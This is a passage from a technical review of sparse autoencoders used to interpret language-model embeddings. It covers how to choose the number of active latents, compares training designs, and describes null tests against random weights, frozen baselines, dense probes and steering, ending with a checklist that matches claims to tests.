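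A larger experiment used 50 concepts with random correlations in 100 dimensions, and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes concepts, with those for common concepts affected most |
| 11 | The latents match the true concepts |
| 18 | Some latents mix concepts, but many are still correct |

At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true concepts and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

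They regard this mixing as a form of *hedging*, a problem they and Dulka described in 2025 for dictionaries with fewer latents than concepts. In both cases the autoencoder can't represent every concept present, so it can lower its error by making latents also partly represent concepts that usually occur with their own.

A low L0 early in training can also cause lasting errors. Many latents were still wrong at the end of training when the L0 rose from 2 to the correct 11, whereas the autoencoder learned the correct concepts when the L0 fell from 20 to 11. This fits with CSRv2's schedule, which gradually lowers the number of active latents, although CSRv2 may end at an L0 that is far too low by this standard.

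### Why the usual plots reject the correct dictionary

Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve. In the model with 50 concepts, the correct dictionary has a higher reconstruction error than one that mixes concepts when L0 is below 11. A researcher who relied on the plot in that range would reject a training method that found exactly the right directions.

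The comparison is still useful at the true L0 or above, where the correct dictionary no longer has this handicap. At a smaller L0, a method may have lower error because its encoder is better or because it hedges more effectively, and the error alone can't distinguish the two. This could be one reason why designs that differ clearly in reconstruction, such as TopK and JumpReLU, have similar interpretability scores.

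### Using the decoder to look for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's embeddings, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain part of the same concept, their building directions should be more alike. The test has four steps:

1. Train several autoencoders on the same embeddings, with the same number of latents but different values of L0.
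2. Scale each building direction $d_i$ to length 1 and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. Average the absolute values. For $h$ latents, this gives
$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| .$$
4. Plot $c_{dec}$ against L0, and choose the L0 just above the point where $c_{dec}$ starts to rise sharply on the low side.

Absolute values are needed because mixing can be positive or negative. If two directions of length 1 are perpendicular except that each contains 0.3 of a third direction, their cosine similarity is 0.09. Absorption also raises the average. A "dog" latent and a "cat" latent that had both fully absorbed "animal" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

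In the model with 50 concepts, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same result, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. The test also roughly worked when the model had only 40 dimensions for the 50 concepts, so that their directions had to overlap.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At layer 5, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Average performance also peaked at about 200 on more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, in which a classifier has to recognise a labelled concept from only a few latents. At layer 12, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most public autoencoders with a listed L0 have fewer than 100 latents active, which the researchers conclude is usually too few.

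The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, since $c_{dec}$ uses no labels. But an L0 of about 200 is hard to reconcile with the letter tests, where the best L0 for the same model was between 25 and 100. The letter tests scored the single best latent for each letter, while sparse probing could combine several latents. The autoencoders also differed in width and training. So the best L0 may depend on whether we want one readable latent per concept or a small group of latents that together contain the information.

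Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge several limits of their test. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so the test is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at choosing an exact one. The test also agreed less with sparse probing at high L0, and it requires training many autoencoders. They tried adjusting the L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

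A dictionary may not have a single correct L0 for all its latents. At an L0 of 750, most latents responded more weakly to arbitrary inputs than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but there was also a separate group of very strong responses. The researchers suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0.

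The test also assumes that the true directions are not unusually similar to one another. If a model represents "dog" and "wolf" with similar directions, a correct dictionary should reproduce that similarity. Comparing different values of L0 on the same embeddings reduces this problem, but a lower $c_{dec}$ isn't always better.

### When too many latents are active

Raising the L0 to be safe also has risks. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether latents recur between training runs, tests TopK on artificial data with eight concepts active per input. Recovery was best when $k$ was exactly eight. The paper suggests that $k$ may be too high if separate runs reconstruct well but learn different latents, and too low if they learn the same latents but reconstruct badly. However, the data had 40 concepts in only eight dimensions, far fewer dimensions than real embeddings have, so almost any eight directions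 could reconstruct an embedding perfectly.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, found a much steeper drop. They made embeddings from 128 concepts in 42 dimensions, with three concepts in half of the embeddings and 20 in the other half. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the share of concepts for which an autoencoder with 8,192 latents learned a closely matching direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9:

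| Method | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, $k$ = 20 | 98.4% |
| TopK, $k$ = 30 | 24.2% |
| TopK, $k$ = 50 | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, wide range of target densities | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, range too low | 3.9% |

With $k$ at 20, TopK can use just enough latents for the embeddings with the most active concepts. It fails at 50 because 50 directions are more than enough to span a 42-dimensional space, so the limit hardly constrains the code. The drop between 20 and 30 is more worrying, since a researcher who didn't know the true number of active concepts could easily choose 30. The results were different with a looser threshold of 0.8, so some of the failed latents may have been fairly close to a true concept.

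Chen and colleagues propose Group Bias Adaptation, which controls the density of each latent instead of the L0. It divides the latents into groups with different target densities, then adjusts each latent's bias during training to bring its density close to the target. They motivate the method with an effect they call neuron resonance, in which a latent reliably learns a single concept if it is active about as often as that concept occurs. Requiring activity to be spread evenly forces rare and common concepts to have the same density, and using several groups avoids this.

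The last row of the table shows that the method depends on the range of target densities. Every concept was active on about 9% of embeddings. The method recovered all 128 concepts with targets from 0.1% to 50%, but only five with targets from 0.1% to 1%. In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues describe the method as tuning-free, which seems fair only if the targets cover a wide enough range. Because all the concepts were equally common, the test doesn't show how well the method finds rare concepts alongside common ones.

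### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders apply the idea behind Matryoshka embeddings to the dictionary. The first few latents have to rebuild the embedding on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction loss adds up the errors for several group sizes:

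$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

This discourages absorption when a general latent belongs to a smaller group than the more specific latents. Suppose the smallest group contains "animal" but not "dog". On a text about dogs, that group has an error of 1 if the "animal" latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Leaving "animal" inactive therefore adds 1 to the loss, whereas it adds nothing in an ordinary autoencoder. General concepts also have a good chance of ending up in the smallest group, because they are common and so reduce its error on many inputs.

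But the smallest group has too few latents for all the concepts, which is when hedging occurs. A numerical example in the proof from *Sparse but Wrong* fits this case. If 40% of inputs contain only the general concept and another 40% contain both concepts, a single latent that points exactly at the general concept leaves an average error of 0.40. Adding some of the specific concept to its direction reduces the error to 0.15. The nested loss could therefore keep the "animal" latent active on dogs while tilting its direction towards "dog".

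Nesting also doesn't solve the problem of rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs, including Matryoshka, on embeddings generated from 3,200 concepts, whose frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. Even with L0 set to the true value of 20 and one latent per concept, all four designs recovered only the most common concepts.

### Budgets that vary between inputs

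Half of Chen and colleagues' embeddings contained three concepts and the other half contained 20, so no fixed $k$ could suit them all. The number of concepts probably differs just as much between texts, which is the main argument for letting the number of active latents vary.

BatchTopK shares a budget of active features across a batch and keeps only the largest activations. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which rare concepts with large activations crowd out common ones with small activations. A weak activation that is essential for understanding one input can be dropped in favor of a stronger one on an unrelated input.

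Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two methods that set the number of active features for each input. AdaptiveK predicts it from a learned measure of the input's complexity. Top-AFA calculates it from the length of the embedding. If the directions of the active features are nearly perpendicular, the squared activations should add up to roughly the squared length of the embedding. For an embedding with a squared length of 26 and candidate activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0.5, Top-AFA would keep the first three, because 16 + 9 + 1 = 26.

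Top-AFA avoids choosing an L0, but its calculation assumes that active directions are nearly orthogonal. If two active directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and activations of 1, the squared length is 3 instead of 2, and the method would look for three concepts when only two are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that Top-AFA has another setting that may affect the L0, and seems to activate far more latents than most researchers would consider practical. Even if AdaptiveK predicted the right number of latents, it could still activate the wrong ones, or their directions could be incorrect.

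A variable budget also can't help if an embedding doesn't contain enough information to separate its concepts, as in Cui and colleagues' example of three directions in a plane. They propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to coordinates that mix more concepts. They report that this makes latents more interpretable, but it requires estimating how many concepts each coordinate mixes. It also assumes the coordinates are meaningful, which is questionable for embeddings whose axes are arbitrary.

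### Description length instead of L0

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024 that researchers choose autoencoders by *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to write down the codes. L0 counts every active latent equally, but the number of bits also depends on how many latents there are and how predictable each one is. A latent that is always on adds 1 to the L0, but only its strength takes any bits to record.

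L0 and description length differ most clearly for very large dictionaries. There are about 75 million ways to choose five active latents out of 100, so specifying one combination takes about 26 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for each combination would reduce the L0 from 5 to 1, but specifying the active latent would still take about 26 bits. The larger dictionary is therefore better by L0 but not by description length. If we also count the bits needed to store the directions, the smaller dictionary has a much shorter total description.

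Choosing the shortest description doesn't automatically prevent absorption. In the earlier example, 10% of texts are about animals and 4% are about dogs. If we record separately whether each latent is active, the correct latents take 0.71 bits per text and the absorbed ones take 0.57, so absorption gives the shorter description. This advantage disappears if we record whether the "dog" latent is active only for texts already marked as "animal", because the correct latents then also take 0.57 bits. To stop favouring absorption, the method of counting bits has to account for which concepts imply others, but the autoencoder was partly meant to find those relationships.

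Comparing description lengths also requires autoencoders with nearly the same reconstruction error, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out. For a dictionary of a given size, changing the L0 usually changes the error too, so the method can't be used to choose the L0.

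## Checking sparse features against random baselines and dense probes

A sparse autoencoder will return thousands of latents for almost any embeddings, even when researchers choose the L0 carefully, and a language model will write a description of each one. A null test checks how good the results would look if there were nothing to find.

### What a null test has to hold fixed

A null test repeats the whole analysis in a setting where the claim is false by construction. Everything else should stay the same, including the texts, number of latents, L0, amount of training and scoring method. Deng and colleagues' Gaussian control did not meet this standard, because it also lacked the ordinary correlations of real embeddings.

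The right control depends on the claim. To show that a description fits a feature, we can compare that description with another feature's description. To show that the feature reflects something a language model learned, we can train the same autoencoder on a model with random weights and compare the results. To show that the feature is useful, we need to compare it with the best method that doesn't use it.

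A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a latent for the word "papers" is easy to describe, but even an untrained network embeds "papers" differently from other words.

### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on three randomised versions of them. The first version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the learned token embeddings. The third used the weights Pythia had before training. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents and took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent.

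In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar, and training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern.

Scores were near chance for a noise control, in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the word "papers" entered the network as a different vector every time. This shows that not every set of latents scores well with this method, so the randomised networks must contain something describable.

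Latents from the randomised models responded to individual words such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks", and word identity seems to be much of what these latents encode. Random weights transform every occurrence of "papers" in a similar way, so an autoencoder can detect the word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

In the small Pythia-70M model, the randomised versions did score somewhat lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks. The gap may have narrowed because the autoencoders had 64 latents per embedding dimension, so larger models had more latents, and each could be more specific.

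Heap and colleagues calculated *token entropy* to measure what the scores missed. It is like label entropy, with tokens as the classes. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to 20 different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 20$, or about 3.

| Source of the embeddings | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | High | Rises in later layers |
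| Randomised models | Often similar | Tends to stay low |
| Trained model given noise | Near chance | High throughout |

High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the noise control also had it. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and high scores, which we would expect from a feature that detects an idea people can express in many different words. In the randomised models, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse descriptions.

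Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness. They also calculated it only from the examples that activated each latent most, so a latent for an abstract concept could look simple if one word produced all its strongest activations.

Simon and Zou's test with shuffled weights fits this pattern, because the only matches that remained were with amino acid types, which are that model's tokens.

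### Does text already have sparse structure?

One reply is that the autoencoders are correctly describing the random networks. Suppose that the input to a network is already a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse code $z$ stays the same, so an autoencoder may still recover $z$. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, which may add sparsity. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, passing plain Gaussian data through a small random network made the data easier to represent with a sparse code. They leave open whether their main result comes more from sparsity already in the data or from sparsity the network adds.

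This reply is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. But a high score still doesn't show that the model learned the features in training, because the autoencoder may have found structure that was already in the text.

The null test may be more informative for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite the work on chess models described earlier, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the input the way many language concepts are.

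### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether training the autoencoder matters. Its 3,200 artificial concepts, described earlier, share only 100 dimensions. When the concepts occurred with realistically uneven frequencies, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect how many concepts each design recovered.

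The low recovery rates look less severe if we weight concepts by how often they occur. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that recovered only the concepts in either group would miss most concepts, but a much smaller share of the activations on a typical input. It would still be of little use for finding rare concepts.

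When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The embeddings evidently contained enough information to find the right dictionary, so BatchTopK's failure came from its training. But these embeddings had 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the language model embeddings in the paper's other experiments, where about 160 latents are active in 2,304 dimensions.

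For those embeddings, nobody knows the true concepts, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines that keep one part random:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions that build the embedding | When each latent is active, and how strongly |
| Frozen encoder | The directions that read the embedding | Each latent's activation threshold and building direction |
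| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each building direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | When each latent is active, and part of its building direction |

The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. According to the paper's summary, the baselines reached 0.87 in interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On sparse probing with only the single best latent, they reached 0.69 against 0.72. Results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 show how the baselines differ:

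| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing but does much worse in editing, where the soft-frozen decoder is the best baseline. Taking the best of the three baselines for each measure therefore overstates how well any one of them performs overall. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs each.

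The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A building direction of length 1 can consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times the direction of some concept, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine similarity with the concept would then be 0.6, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The paper's claim that these latents are very unlikely to align with concepts therefore holds only for near-perfect alignment, because the constraint still allows substantial partial alignment.

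The frozen encoder is a stricter test for interpretability, because a description has to predict when a latent is active, and training freely determines this in the other two baselines. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, so random reading directions can produce a fair number of describable latents. The rest scored 0.7 or lower, well below the trained autoencoder's average of 0.90.

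The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at both, so an edit that changes nothing could get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, all the autoencoders scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One of the baselines for Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, but still scored 0.485 in editing. The editing scores in those two settings are therefore poor evidence that random parts work as well as trained ones, and the layer 12 scores are more informative.

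The paper presents its results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The criticism holds up even though "match" is too strong a word for some of the comparisons. Random building directions can achieve a probing score of 0.69, so that score alone doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right concepts.

### False discoveries among thousands of latents

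Random latents do well in probing partly because there are so many to choose from. If 32,768 latents were all unrelated to sentiment, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this using *knockoffs*, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. It works as follows:

1. Create an artificial partner for each latent, with the same correlations to the other latents but no additional information about the label.
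2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the latents and their partners together.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of its partner's weight from the size of its own. Call the result $W$.
4. Keep the latents for which $W$ is above a threshold $t$.

If a latent adds no information about the label, it is interchangeable with its partner, so $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many above $t$ are there by chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, we choose the smallest $t$ for which

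$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W \le -t}{\text{number with } W \ge t} \le 0.1 .$$

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using an autoencoder for Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 of the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Selecting 129 latents satisfies the rule only if at most 11 latents were below $-t$.

The 10% guarantee depends on the partners being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but latent activations are usually zero and never negative, so a latent and its partner may not be interchangeable. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false.

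Enkhbayar interprets the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. A latent for French might be coherent but unrelated to sentiment. Another might carry information about sentiment that other latents already provide, or have an effect too weak to detect. The selected latents also don't necessarily cause anything the model does.

Choosing candidates by average activation probably excluded many rare latents, so the experiment provides little evidence about the sparsest ones. Seven of the ten latents with the highest $W$ were active on more than half of the inputs, although the third-ranked latent was active on only 5%.

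### Do the same features come back?

If a feature belongs to the language model, we might expect a second autoencoder to find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same texts in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents per autoencoder, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

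The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine runs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of one run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK ones. Consistency was also higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training.

Some latents that appeared in only one run were still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.865, even though its closest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear, although shared latents had higher scores on average.

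In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures because the study compared only building directions and used a smaller dictionary.

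The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that rarer latents tended to be less reproducible, though a significant number of their unshared latents were active quite often. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also tended to detect simpler things. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

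But the unstable latents weren't pure noise, because together their building directions covered much the same part of the embedding space in each run. The autoencoders seem to have learned different axes for the same region, which is a smaller version of the problem with dense coordinates.

Small dictionaries can be very stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an autoencoder with only 15 latents, trained on sentence-level embeddings from a reasoning model, had an average match rate of 93.3% across five runs. Such a small dictionary may be useful for sorting reasoning steps into broad categories, but it can't provide the detailed features that researchers usually want.

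The runs being compared must start from different random weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders in the public Gemma Scope collection began with the same seed, so some of their similarity could come from that shared start. Matching latents by building direction alone can also mislead. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes a check in which shuffled copies of an autoencoder keep identical building directions but produce different codes. Comparing activations, or the effects of removing each latent, would reveal the difference.

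### Dense probes and known concepts

A feature could pass all these tests and still not be useful in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether sparse features improve *probes*, classifiers that detect a concept from a model's embeddings. A dense probe uses the whole embedding, while a sparse probe uses a few latents. In this study, those were usually the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples.

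The latents are computed from the embedding, so they can't contain information it lacks. They could still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has fewer ways to learn the wrong pattern.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, mainly using embeddings from Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first choosing only among dense methods and then with sparse probes added. With plenty of balanced data, sparse probes did best on validation data for 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't improve the average score when there were very few examples or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with dense logistic regression, sparse probes did no better when some labels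 were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

A feature that seems good can fail on new data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. The latent was mostly limited to the English phrase, so "mentions of living rooms" was too broad a description.

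The apparent advantage of sparse probes also depended heavily on the baseline. When sparse probes could use each latent's highest activation over a whole text, they beat dense probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the dense probes combine information from all the tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

Probes worked better with autoencoders that had less sparse codes (a higher L0), and with more latents per probe. The researchers caution that probing is only one use of autoencoders, and that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might offer little advantage over a dense probe.

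### Interpretability and steering

Another use is steering, which means adding a feature's building direction to a model's embeddings to change what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder's average interpretability score with its average steering score. The steering score ranges from 0 to 2 and is high only if the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and remains fluent.

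The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders (L0 of about 50), and roughly zero or negative for those with an L0 above 500. Each of those groups had only 15 autoencoders, so the trend is suggestive at best.

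Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. They report that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanished after selection, but the correlation they calculated (−0.07) was between interpretability and the percentage *gain* from selection. An autoencoder that already steered well may have had less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected latents. Both scores are averages for whole autoencoders, so the study also can't show whether the more interpretable latents within an autoencoder are better for steering.

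As with probing, the comparison should include a method that works directly with the embeddings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of switching a model's output language. A direction calculated from the difference between average embeddings scored 84.5, while a similar method using sparse autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the sparse code may not explain the whole gap.

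### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

A dense probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argues that the negative results therefore don't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Probing and steering both start with a known concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder can produce a list of concepts that nobody specified in advance. Researchers could use the list to look for unexpected sources of bias in a model or unknown predictors of a health outcome.

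Kantamneni and colleagues give two small examples. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent often conflicted with the labels, and the sentences it flagged were usually ungrammatical. In a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing, a useful latent responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

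They later used an ordinary dense classifier to find both problems, so the autoencoder wasn't necessary. But both datasets already had labels, and a dense classifier should do well when labels are available. They also note that a dense classifier yields one broad direction, while an autoencoder can separate several patterns that contribute to it.

Discovery also depends less on the features themselves. Once a latent has suggested that AI texts end in full stops, we can check the last character of each text without the autoencoder, so it doesn't matter much whether the latent would reappear in another run or whether the language model uses it. We still need to know whether sparse autoencoders suggest more true and surprising hypotheses than simpler methods, such as clustering the texts or asking a language model to compare them. A dictionary with a frozen encoder would be a good control here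 too, since some of its latents are also easy to describe.

### Matching tests to claims

The most demanding claim is that the language model itself uses a feature, and it needs more than a successful edit. Replacing an embedding with an edited reconstruction also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the effect could come from the missing part. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original embedding $h$:

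$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ and $z'$ are the codes before and after the edit.

Even then, an edit can work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that one coordinate tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while another strongly affects the output but is always zero on normal inputs. A direction halfway between them will detect the concept, and adding it will change the output, even though the model wasn't using that direction before the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues that demonstrates this problem.

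The checklist below combines their recommendations with the controls discussed above:

| Claim | Basic test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Predict activations on new texts, including random ones, and compare with another feature's description | Add near misses, such as translations or related concepts |
| The language model learned the feature | Repeat the analysis on a model with random weights | Use labels that individual tokens can't explain |
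| Training the autoencoder mattered | Compare with frozen encoders and decoders | Repeat with several seeds and report each measure separately |
| The feature isn't specific to one run | Retrain from different random weights and match directions | Match activations and the effects of removal too |
| The feature is related to a label | Test on new data and correct for the number of latents examined | Check for confounding and leaked labels |
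| The feature helps detect a known concept | Compare with a dense probe that has the same labels, tokens and tuning | Test on a different kind of text |
| The feature helps control the output | Compare with directions calculated directly from the embeddings | Measure side effects on unrelated tasks |
| The language model uses the feature | Edit the feature while keeping the reconstruction error | Compare with edits of the same size and test for alternative routes |
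| The feature reveals something new | Confirm the hypothesis on new data without the autoencoder | Compare the number of confirmed hypotheses with simpler methods |
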